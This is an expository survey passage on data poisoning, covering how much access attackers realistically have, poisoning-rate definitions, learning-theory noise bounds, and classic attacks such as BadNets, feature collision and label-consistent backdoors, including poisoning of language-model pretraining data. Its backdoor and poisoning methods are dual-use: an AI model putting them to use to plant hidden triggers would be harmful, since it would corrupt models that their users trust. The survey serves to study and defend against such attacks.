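# What a data poisoning attacker can realistically control

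## Data poisoning and how an attacker's access is described

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a machine learning model misbehaves after training. An attacker can do this by changing some of the material the model will learn from, without breaking into the developer's computers or ever seeing the model. Much of that material is on the public web, outside the developer's control. How much an attacker can change, and at what price, depends on the many people and programs that handle the data between its original source and the finished model.

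A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the function examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For an image classifier, an example is a picture with a label such as "stop sign". In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in existing text. The text already contains the correct token, so no separate label is needed. Because the examples determine the model's behavior, rather than rules written by hand, someone who controls a few examples can sometimes control part of that behavior.

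In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a finished model, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph, and the model misclassifies it even though it was properly trained. The model's parameters don't change, so it still gives its usual answer for unaltered photographs. A poisoning attack affects everyone who uses the model because it changes the parameters. The boundary is less settled for systems that look up documents while they answer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts planted text in such a document store as poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes it as indirect prompt injection, an attack on a model already in use.

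Training data also contains many accidental errors. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that large models tolerate a lot of random label noise, while tiny amounts of adversarial noise can produce targeted errors. According to *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), the difference is that chance determines which examples are wrong under random noise, while a poisoner chooses the targets within a budget.

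### From a web page to a trained model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a family of language models at the Allen Institute for AI, so it provides actual figures for each step of the pipeline.

Training data comes from sources such as news sites, encyclopedias and code repositories. A site's owner can write anything there, and so can anyone who later acquires the domain or steals a password. Visitors can also write there if the site accepts comments or edits.

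A crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, collects the content. Ettinger and colleagues took 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which together held 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the plain text and used rules to discard pages from blocklisted addresses, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original total. Exact copies alone made up 67% of the 38.8 billion, so an attacker who publishes the same page many times should not expect every copy to reach the training data.

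Some data also needs labels, which often come from someone other than the sample's author. Annotators may supply them, or a program may take a caption from the page around an image. In malware detection, as Vassilev and colleagues describe it, an attacker can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine its label. Pretraining text has no label of this kind, but Ettinger and colleagues used classifiers to score each web document for topic and quality, and the quality score determines how often a document appears in training. In one example, the bottom 40% of documents are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. Only the developer sets this mixture, but it can repeat any document that passed the earlier stages.

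Pretraining, the first and largest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one on material such as code and mathematics, and one on long documents. Post-training came last. It started with fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, followed by tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

Posting on a website does not give an attacker access to post-training data, but working as an annotator or contributing to a public instruction dataset might. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) places post-training data out of reach for arbitrary web participants. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations typically rely on crowdsourcing or open-source communities for instruction data, which is hard to vet, and *Sequential Data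 Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats every post-training stage as drawing on potentially untrusted sources.

Once data reaches the developer, only employees and intruders can still tamper with it. In their guidance *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners tell organisations to protect data against insiders and malicious network activity from the moment they take it in.

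Placing text at a source is therefore some way from getting it into training. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) observes that earlier studies worked mainly on making attacks stronger or stealthier and assumed that the poisoned samples would be in the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate the missing step as an inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on the web ends up in the final training set. They multiply three factors:

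p = P(the page accepts the text) × P(the extracted copy contains it) × P(the filters keep it)

Site owners control whether a page accepts the attacker's text, crawler operators and data providers control whether accepted text is captured, and model developers control whether captured text stays in the final set. An outside attacker therefore has little or no direct control over any of these steps. If a fraction p of attempted placements reach the final set, an attacker who wants m poisoned documents there must attempt about m/p placements. For example, if p is 1%, 100 documents take about 10,000 attempts.

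### Index datasets and snapshot datasets

Developers often start from a dataset that someone else has published, and how it was published determines when an outsider can interfere with it. An index dataset is a list of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the content themselves. A snapshot dataset is a stored copy of web content taken at a certain time. Carlini and colleagues call these "distributed" and "centralized" datasets. LAION-5B is an index of five billion image addresses with captions. The images come to several hundred terabytes, and storage costs, privacy and copyright all give publishers reasons to release a list instead. Wikipedia and Common Crawl publish snapshots.

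Carlini and colleagues write entry i of an index as a pair (urlᵢ, cᵢ), where cᵢ is the caption or label. The dataset's makers collected the entry at time tᵢ, and a user downloads it at a later time tᵢ′. Whoever controls the URL at tᵢ′ controls what the user receives from it, even if the makers saw something harmless at tᵢ. But this attacker cannot change the caption or add URLs to the index.

A snapshot includes a malicious edit only if the edit is still in place when the content is copied at time tᵢ. If moderators take time Δ to notice and undo the edit, the attacker has to make it between tᵢ − Δ and tᵢ.

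NSA puts datasets that come straight from a web crawl in a third class, which it rates as riskier. These datasets have no trusted curator to spot a malicious edit, and no original curated version against which a user could check a later download.

### The dimensions of access

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For training data, the "can do" part needs the most unpacking.

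Budget comes first. Let n be the number of clean samples and m the number of poisoned samples that the attacker adds. Then m is the poison count, and the poisoning rate is

m / (n + m)

which is also the definition that Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, use. Adding 100 samples to 9,900 clean ones gives a rate of 1%. To reach a given rate r, the attacker needs m = rn/(1 − r), which grows in step with the dataset: at 990 million clean samples, the same 1% takes 10 million poisoned ones. Whether attacks really need a constant rate, or only a constant count, is an empirical question.

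In other papers, the attacker replaces samples instead of adding them. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) keeps the dataset at a fixed size n and alters a fraction ρ of it, so m poisoned samples give a rate of m/n. The two conventions give nearly the same rate when m is small relative to n, but they differ widely at high rates. When m equals n, adding poisons 50% of the data and replacing poisons all of it. Replacing also requires stronger access, because it removes clean samples.

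The second dimension is the operation an attacker can perform, which may be adding samples, altering their content, relabeling them or deleting them. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) considers limited changes to content or labels, and separately the substitution of up to a fixed number of whole samples. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), the attacker can only relabel. Deletion gets little attention, although a site owner can in effect delete samples by taking pages down or blocking crawlers. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers and found that almost all of this literature relies on insertion or substitution.

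Control of labels is a separate power. In a dirty-label attack, a careful human would call some of the labels wrong, while in a clean-label attack every label looks right.

Timing covers when the attacker acts and whether they can try again. *Exact Certification* assumes an attacker who can change objectives during training. An attacker who posts on a forum must choose the text months before anyone trains on it, and gets no feedback.

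An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (the data, the model and its settings) through gray-box (some of these) to black-box (little or nothing). The cost of an attack includes money, labour and the risk of discovery, and it need not rise in proportion to m. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that factories often buy their sensors from a few suppliers, so one vulnerability gives access to many devices at negligible extra cost. They add that a victim who detects the poison may discard the whole training set, which makes a conspicuous attack costly even if its samples cost little to produce.

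Five of these works show how far apart the assumed attackers can be.

| Work | What the attacker can change | Control of labels | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* | Content, labels or whole samples, up to a limit | Yes, in the general case | Everything, including the parameters at each training step |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | Adds samples | Yes | Data, model and objective, but not the defence |
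| *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* | Labels only | Yes | The class of model, but not the training procedure |
| Carlini and colleagues | Content at a small number of listed addresses | No | The published list of addresses |
| Graf and colleagues | Text on pages that other people own | Not applicable | No inside knowledge, but can run public filtering tools |

The strong assumptions in the upper rows are useful because a guarantee that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less but has the same powers and budget. An attack that depends on seeing the parameters, however, may be useless to a stranger on the web who can't see them.

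### Documents or tokens

A poisoning rate for a language model should also state whether it counts documents or tokens. Suppose an attacker adds one 50-token document to a corpus of 999 clean documents with 1,000 tokens each. The poisoning rate is 1/1,000, or 0.1%, in documents, but 50/999,050, or about 0.005%, in tokens. If the added document were 20,000 tokens long, the rate in documents would still be 0.1%, but the rate in tokens would be about 2%.

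In real corpora, a source's share of documents can differ from its share of tokens. In Ettinger and colleagues' final pretraining mix, scientific PDFs make up about 2.2% of documents but 13.6% of tokens, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up about 0.11% of documents but 0.04% of tokens. A source's share also depends on where it is measured. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up only 0.067% of documents in the larger pool from which the team drew that mix.

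A single study can measure poison by both documents and tokens. Graf and colleagues measure inclusion by document, so a page counts in full even if the only planted text is a comment of about 37 words. When they train models to test the poison's effect, they set its share of tokens, between 0.001% and 0.1%. The percentages from the two parts of such a study cannot be compared directly.

### Backdoors, triggers and attack success

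Some poisoners want a model that is worse at everything, and others want a wrong answer on a few chosen inputs. Many of the best-known attacks plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase or pattern. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier output the attacker's label. The poisoned training samples pair the square with that label, and the model learns the association. The model performs normally on pictures without the square, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor.

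A backdoor attack requires access to the training data and, once the model is in use, to its inputs, because someone must put the trigger into an input. Ordinary users will do this in the attacker's place if the trigger is a phrase that people commonly type, such as a company's name.

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues write it as an average over N test cases:

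ASR = (1/N) × Σ F(yᵢ, M(xᵢ′))

Here xᵢ′ is a test input with the trigger in place, M(xᵢ′) is the poisoned model's output and yᵢ is the correct answer. F is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, or a value in between when success is a matter of degree, such as how insulting a generated text is. If the model gives 180 of 200 triggered images the attacker's label, the success rate is 90%. This rate is hard to interpret without a clean model's result on the same test, because a clean model makes some of those errors too.

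### How NIST divides training-time access

NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy, AI 100-2, in March 2025. For predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or estimate, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities, four of which concern training. An attacker with training data control can insert or modify training samples. An attacker with model control can change the model's parameters, for example by sending malicious updates in federated learning, where many devices train one model together. Source code control allows an attacker to change the training software or the libraries it uses. The fourth, "label limit", is a restriction and means that the attacker cannot set the labels. The other two capabilities, testing data control and query access, concern the deployed model, although a backdoor attacker usually needs testing data control to insert the trigger.

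The list for generative AI is shorter and omits label limit and source code control. It includes training data control, model control, query access, and control of the outside resources that a model reads while in use. In both lists, the taxonomy separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model itself. Fendley and colleagues make much the same distinction and warn that other researchers use "poisoning" for both.

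These categories describe the kind of control an attacker has, but not the amount. A person with one forum comment in the corpus and an employee who can rewrite half of it both count as having training data control, regardless of their poisoning rate, time window or costs. The definition covers only inserting and modifying samples, so an attacker who can only delete them has no obvious place in it.

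## Early models of an attacker who can write to the training set

Learning theorists studied corrupted training data decades before the first backdoor attacks on neural networks. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed the model of learning now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this model, an unknown rule labels each input positive or negative, and the learner (the training procedure) receives random inputs with their correct labels. The learner must, with high probability, produce a model that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new inputs, whatever distribution the inputs come from. In 1985 Valiant let an adversary corrupt some of the examples.

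### Malicious errors

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how much corruption of its training examples a learner can tolerate. Each time the learner requests an example, it gets an honest one with probability 1 − η and anything the adversary chooses with probability η. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of inputs and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power, but cannot remove honest examples or choose which requests to answer.

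Kearns and Li considered errors from faulty teachers and unreliable transmission equipment as well as deliberate sabotage. They chose a worst-case model because they saw no good reason to assume that real errors take a convenient form.

Their main bound is that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the malicious rate η reaches

ε / (1 + ε)

For ε = 1%, this is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%, so 99 bad examples in every 10,000 are enough to make a guarantee of 99% accuracy impossible.

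The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose rules A and B both classify a common input v as positive but disagree on two rare inputs, u and w. Rule A makes u positive and w negative, and rule B does the reverse. Whichever rare input is truly positive makes up 1% of the honest positive examples, and v makes up the rest. The adversary always submits the other rare input as positive. Among 10,000 supposedly positive examples, 99 come from the adversary, and the 9,901 honest ones include about 99 copies of the truly positive rare input. The learner therefore sees about 99 copies each of u and w in both situations, and more data or computing power would not help it tell which rule is true. If it chooses the wrong rule, it misclassifies 1% of positive inputs. In general, the two situations match when η = (1 − η)ε, which rearranges to the bound.

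The adversary in this proof uses very little of the power the model allows. To submit the same input repeatedly, it needs to know the rule and the distribution, but not the learner's internal state.

Random errors are much easier to handle than malicious ones. If labels are flipped at random, efficient algorithms can learn some classes of rules even when nearly half the labels are wrong. Even with malicious errors, for the finite classes of rules that Kearns and Li studied, a learner that searches exhaustively for the rule with the fewest disagreements with the data keeps its error below ε as long as η is below ε/4. The unavoidable damage to average accuracy is thus roughly proportional to the attacker's share of the data.

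### Nasty noise

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) let the adversary see the whole sample before acting. This adversary corrupts the same number of examples on average as under malicious noise, but it chooses which ones to remove and replaces them with arbitrary examples. The paper proved that no algorithm can then achieve an error below 2η, twice the noise rate. A 1% error target therefore requires a noise rate of no more than 0.5%, or about 50 examples in 10,000, compared with 99 under malicious noise.

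*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) explains the doubling with two rules that disagree on a single common input. Suppose that input makes up 2% of the data, so it appears about 200 times in 10,000 examples, always with the same label. A nasty adversary with η = 1% relabels 100 of the 200 copies. The labels are then evenly split, so the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess means it misclassifies 2% of all inputs. A malicious adversary can't change the honest copies, so it would need about 200 copies with the opposite label to balance them.

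These limits apply to models that always give the same answer to the same input. A model that guesses at random, with equal odds, on the disputed input is wrong on it only half the time. Blanc proved that randomised models can halve the best achievable error under malicious noise, to ½ · η/(1 − η). Under nasty noise they can reduce it from 2η to 1.5η, or to η if the learner knows the distribution of inputs. Blanc notes that the harsher limits depend on an input that appears many times. Without such an input, a deterministic model can do about as well as a randomised one.

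*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that how much an attacker gains from choosing which examples to corrupt depends on what the learner knows about the distribution. If an efficient algorithm must work for every distribution, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent, so any class that is efficiently learnable at malicious rate η is also efficiently learnable at nasty rate η. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap can be arbitrarily large under a standard cryptographic assumption. For any ratio r, an efficient algorithm can learn some task at malicious rate η, but no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on that task at nasty rate η/r.

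The learner in that construction exploits inputs that appear with opposite labels, since the adversary must have written at least one of the two examples. A nasty adversary can delete the honest copy, which removes the contradiction. For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, the gap shrinks to a factor of two.

The malicious noise model gives an attacker access similar to that of an outsider contributing to an open collection, while the nasty noise model gives access similar to that of someone with permission to edit the finished file. Both models assume the attacker knows far more than either person would probably know.

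### Aiming at one test case

Malicious-noise and nasty-noise bounds concern error averaged over all inputs, but an attacker who cares about a single input can direct all of the corruption at it. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case. The attacker sees the training sample and one test input with its correct label, alters up to a fraction η of the sample, and succeeds if the trained model gets that input wrong. The paper gives the example of a business that plants fake likes and comments on a social network to push its content to particular users.

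The damage now depends on η and on the flexibility of the model, which is usually measured by the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible combination. Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2022 that if some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is proportional to dη. In the agnostic setting, where there may be no such rule, Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the best achievable excess error (the error beyond that of the best rule in the class) is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

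Their proof uses d coins with unknown biases. Each training example is one toss of one coin, and the model must predict a further toss. With 100 coins and 100,000 tosses, each coin gets about 1,000. An attacker who may change only 10 tosses (η = 0.01%) can change 10 tosses of the coin the model must predict, corrupting 1% of that coin's tosses, a hundred times the overall rate. The formula gives an excess error on the order of 10%. Under nasty noise, the same η forces an average error of only about 0.02%.

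The square root appears because the tosses are random. As a single coin's bias moves from ½ − √η to ½ + √η, a good model has to switch from predicting tails to predicting heads. Somewhere in that range, a shift of about η in the apparent bias must change the chance of predicting heads by about √η. An attacker who picks a coin with that bias and knows the result of the test toss shifts the training tosses in the opposite direction.

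Deterministic learners fare much worse in the agnostic setting. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads falls within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time. By changing 100 tosses, or 1%, the attacker can nearly always put the majority on the wrong side. A model that follows the majority then fails almost every time instead of half the time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can do this to any deterministic learner. Randomised learners avoid this because their probabilities change only gradually with the data. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that this protection can hold even if the attacker sees the learner's random bits in advance.

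This attacker can still read and edit the training sample, as in the nasty noise model. But to concentrate a budget on a target, an attacker mainly needs to know which examples affect that target, and an outsider who can only add data may know that too.

### Four founding attacks

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from the mail its users receive. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter periodically, for instance every week, and an attacker who can only send email. They assumed that the attacker can write any message body but not the headers, and that the filter always learns the attacker's messages as spam.

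SpamBayes gives each word w a raw score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, or "ham":

P(w) = s / (s + h)

Here, s is the fraction of spam messages that contain the word w, and h is the fraction of ham messages that do. The attacker's messages are full of ordinary words, so training on them as spam raises the scores of words that legitimate correspondents use. If a word appears in 20 of 5,000 ham messages and 2 of 5,000 spam messages, its score is about 0.09. Training on 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to about 0.83.

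In the experiments, adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless to most users. These messages made up 1% of the training set, but each contained a large part of a dictionary. At 204 messages, or 2%, the attack text drawn from online newsgroups contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original dataset, so the poisoning rate measured in tokens was about 86%. Nelson and colleagues noted this imbalance, and they set aside the possibility that someone inspects the training mail.

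They also tested a narrower attack, in which a contractor wants to stop a competitor's bid from reaching a client. With 300 attack messages against a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30% of the words in the target email changed the filter's classification of 60% of targets. There were only 20 targets, so this figure is rough.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) assumes an attacker with a great deal of knowledge but modest write access. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The attacker can add training samples with labels of their choice but can't alter existing samples. Biggio and colleagues reasoned that attackers usually can't access a training database directly but can get samples into it. Their example is malware collection, where public repositories and honeypots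 (decoy systems that attract attacks) gather samples for training.

Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the learning algorithm and the training data. The attacker can then calculate how the boundary will move as an added sample changes, and adjust the sample step by step until the error stops rising. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single added image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they displayed. They reported that results varied widely between runs, which they attributed to the small datasets. One image in 101 is a rate of about 1%, at which the malicious-error bound makes only about one percentage point of error unavoidable. That bound describes the best possible learner with unlimited data, and an SVM trained on 100 images is far from that.

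In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the attacker trains the model. A customer sends out a description of a neural network, and a malicious contractor returns the trained parameters. The contractor can add poisoned data, change the training settings or write the parameters by hand. The only constraints are that the network must keep the customer's design and pass an accuracy test on images the contractor hasn't seen. In a variant, the victim downloads a ready-made model and adapts it to a new task.

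Gu and colleagues carried out most of their attacks by poisoning the training set. In the digit experiments, the trigger was a few bright pixels in the corner of the image. One network labelled more than 99% of triggered digits as the attacker wanted, while its average error on clean digits was slightly lower than an honestly trained network's. In the experiments on US road signs, a small sticker made the model classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

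The extra access mattered in two ways. For some of the digit attacks, training did not converge until Gu and colleagues changed its settings, which an attacker who controls only the data could not do. And when they adapted the backdoored road-sign model to Swedish signs, the trigger lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. They strengthened this effect by multiplying selected parameters directly, which is not data poisoning. With a factor of 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

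Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training data and can add only a few images to a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000. Five slightly varied copies of one photograph, labelled as another person, were enough to make the system accept that photograph as the other person. Making a particular pair of glasses work as a trigger for any wearer took about 50 images, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

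Five images in 600,000 are less than 0.001% of the dataset, but they are a much larger share of the target person's images. The dataset covered 1,283 people, with an average of roughly 470 images each, so five extra images are about 1% of an average person's total and 57 are about 11%. Chen and colleagues also sampled 90 images per person in every pass through the data, so the poison would have even more influence if the target had few images.

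### Whether these attackers were insiders

A common criticism of early poisoning research is that it assumed an insider. The four attacks give a mixed answer.

| Attack | Attacker's position | What the attacker can change | Knowledge of the victim's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Outside, sends email | Adds message text | The filter's method; in the simplest case, only the language of the mail |
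| Biggio and colleagues | Outside, submits samples | Adds samples and labels | Algorithm and training data |
| Gu and colleagues | Trains the model for the victim | Data, settings and parameters | Everything but the victim's test images |
| Chen and colleagues | Inside the data team, or an intruder there | Adds images and labels | None |

The criticism is wrong about the spam attack, which requires only an email address. It is right about BadNets if a contractor counts as an insider, but Gu and colleagues presented this as a departure from existing work, which they wrote typically let the attacker influence only a fixed proportion of the data. They argued that a stronger attacker was justified because many users outsource the training of neural networks, which is expensive.

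The other two attacks are harder to classify. Biggio and colleagues assumed an outside attacker with knowledge that few outsiders have. They called the assumption of such knowledge generally unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker could use similar data instead. Chen and colleagues described their threat model as the weakest in the literature, yet they expected an insider or intruder in the data collection team to deliver the images. "Weak" therefore refers to how little the attacker knows and how few images they insert. The access needed to insert even five labelled images may be the hardest part of the attack to obtain.

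### For and against worst-case access

A better-founded complaint is that many papers don't explain how the attacker gets data into the training set. Carlini and colleagues, whose own attacks rely on expired domains and well-timed Wikipedia edits, wrote that an "exceptionally vast literature" presumes an adversary who can modify the training set, then studies how harmful and stealthy attacks can be, how to defend against them and how to defeat those defences. They suggested that this neglect might help explain why they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. Biggio and colleagues addressed the question in one sentence. Nelson and colleagues are an exception, since they described several ways a victim might come to train on the attacker's email.

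Recent papers still assume that the attacker can write to the training set. In *DSA*, the density-aware attack mentioned earlier, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) describe an adversary who contaminates a public dataset but has no control over the victim's training. Formally, this adversary "has poisoning access" to a fraction of the data, picks that fraction at random, and replaces each chosen image and its label. The paper doesn't explain how someone could overwrite random entries in a public dataset, including their labels. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) goes further by assuming the all-knowing attacker described earlier, who may replace whole samples.

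In the second paper, the assumption is appropriate because the aim is a guarantee. Let T be the set of all training sets that the assumed attacker could produce, and let J be the harm that results from training on one of them. *Exact Certification* encodes the whole process, from altered data through training to testing, as one optimisation problem and finds the largest J over all of T. If a weaker attacker can produce only the training sets in a smaller set T′ contained in T, then

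max J over T′ ≤ max J over T

and the guarantee covers the weaker attacker too.

The condition that T′ lies inside T is easy to overlook. *Exact Certification* fixes the number and order of samples, so each poisoned sample replaces a clean one. A forum user who adds 100 posts makes the dataset larger, so a guarantee against 100 replacements doesn't strictly apply, even though replacing samples seems to give an attacker more power than adding them. The guarantee also holds for one particular random seed. Much of the drawback of assuming the worst case is the computation it requires, and the method achieves exact results only for small, linear models.

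The inequality does not help with attacks. A training set in T that causes great harm shows what an attacker with full access could do, but it shows nothing about a weaker attacker unless that attacker could have produced the same training set. Wang and colleagues report attack success rates above 99% before any defence. After defences that fine-tune the model on clean data, they report success rates 50 to 85 percentage points higher than those of the strongest rival attacks. This matters to defenders because a defence that fails against this attack does not stop everyone with that access. But the 99% figure assumes the attacker already has access, so a practical risk estimate also needs the chance that someone obtains it and what it costs them. An experiment in which researchers start by editing their own copy of the dataset measures neither.

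## Whether the attacker can choose the labels

An attacker who gets an image into a training set may have no control over its label, because annotators or programs often supply the labels. Researchers developed clean-label attacks partly for this weaker attacker, but people often use the term without distinguishing between two conditions, that a careful human would agree with every label and that the attacker has no say in the labelling.

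*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the labels look right and that the attacker cannot choose them. The attacker leaves images online for a scraper to collect and relies on an honest expert to label them correctly. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), the attacker supplies both images and labels and could choose any label, but uses only labels that look right so that an inspector finds nothing odd. Labels can also look wrong when the attacker cannot choose them. For example, someone who takes over an image address in an index dataset can swap the picture but not the caption, so the two may visibly disagree.

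### Flipping labels

An attacker with full control of labels can add the target image itself with the wrong label, as Chen and colleagues did with photographs of faces. Label flipping is a more restricted attack in which the attacker changes only the labels of samples already in the dataset.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* measures how few label flips might be enough. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses the class by the sign of the total. The dataset's robustness for a given test point is the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every label in the altered dataset and gives the test point the class the attacker wants.

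Finding that number exactly is NP-complete, so exact search quickly becomes impractical as datasets grow. An upper bound is easier to get. One method adds many copies of the test point with the wanted label, trains a classifier on the enlarged dataset, and counts how many of the original samples it gets wrong. That count is an upper bound because the classifier would fit the data perfectly if the attacker flipped exactly those labels. In a dataset of 1,404 handwritten 0s and 4s, flipping two labels was enough to get one test image of a 0 classified as a 4.

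That result shows that a suitable classifier exists, but ordinary training may produce a different one. When the victim retrained on the altered digits, the new model assigned the test point the attacker's chosen class only 17% of the time on average. Across the five datasets where the average upper bound was about 4% of the labels or less, this success rate ranged from 17% to 55%. It was 97% or more on collections of film reviews and tweets, but the attacker had to flip between 16% and 25% of the labels.

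The attacker in this analysis also sees the whole dataset and picks which labels to change. Annotators and contractors who rank a language model's answers normally see only the samples they are given.

Wrong labels are also fairly easy to find. Turner and colleagues planted 100 mislabelled images with a backdoor trigger in a training set of 50,000. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to sort the training set by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, and someone looking through those 300 would have noticed several clearly wrong labels.

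### Feature collision

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The fish photograph is the target, t. The attacker doesn't alter it or add it to the training data. Instead, they take an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base b, and change it slightly to produce the poison p. Shafahi and colleagues choose the change by solving

p = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

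Here x is a candidate image, and argminₓ selects the candidate that makes the sum smallest. The function f gives an image's features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The final layer uses only these numbers to choose a class. The first term is the squared distance between the candidate's features and the fish's. The second term is the squared distance between the candidate's pixels and those of the dog photograph, weighted by β. A larger β keeps the poison looking more like the original dog but leaves its features further from the fish's.

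The search starts from the dog photograph and alternates between two steps. One adjusts the pixels to bring the features closer to the fish's, and the other moves the pixels back towards the original. The finished image looks like a dog to a person but has almost the same features as the fish.

An annotator correctly labels the poison image "dog". In transfer learning, a common way of adapting a public network to a new task, the developer may keep the layers that compute features fixed and train only the final layer. Training then moves the boundary between the classes until the poison image falls on the dog side. The fish photograph has nearly the same features as the poison image, so it ends up on the dog side too.

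Shafahi and colleagues tried this on InceptionV3, a public network, with 1,801 training images of dogs and fish, one of them poisoned. They repeated the attack on 1,099 different targets and it worked every time, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. They cautioned that transfer learning does not generally allow a 100% success rate. The final layer in this test had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than there were training images, so training could fit every image, including the poison.

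The attack is much harder when the developer retrains all the layers, because retraining corrects the flaw in the early layers that the poison exploits. The poison's features return to those of other dogs, and the fish's features stay the same. To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each poison and used about 50 poisons made from different base images. With the copy at 30% opacity, they made a small network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. When the targets were airplanes, the attack succeeded for 53% of those chosen at random and 70% of those that the clean network had classified least confidently.

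This attacker needs no access to the training data or the labels, but computing f requires the network's parameters. Those are public if the victim builds on a well-known pretrained model. For a private model, the attacker has to guess. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable on models the attacker knows, and treats differences between networks as the main obstacle on models the attacker doesn't know. Its own attack, convex polytope, arranges several poisons so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. The attacker can do this for several known networks together, hoping that the victim's network behaves similarly.

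### Label-consistent backdoors

Feature collision affects one chosen image, but a backdoor has to work on any image that contains the trigger. The attacker therefore has to get the network to rely on the trigger while every label looks right. Turner and colleagues first tried simply adding a small pattern to correctly labelled images of the target class in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Even with the pattern on 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the backdoor worked more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. The network can learn to recognise a picture of a bird from the bird itself, for example, so training does little to make it rely on the pattern.

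Their solution was to make the images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method used a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class. The more effective method changed the pixels directly:

x_adv = argmax L(x′, y, θ), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In this formula, x is the original image, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the parameters of a separate model the attacker has trained. L is that model's loss, a measure of how wrong it is. The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that gives the highest loss without changing the picture by more than ε. A person still sees a bird, but the victim's network can't easily recognise it from its shape and color, so the network learns to use the trigger.

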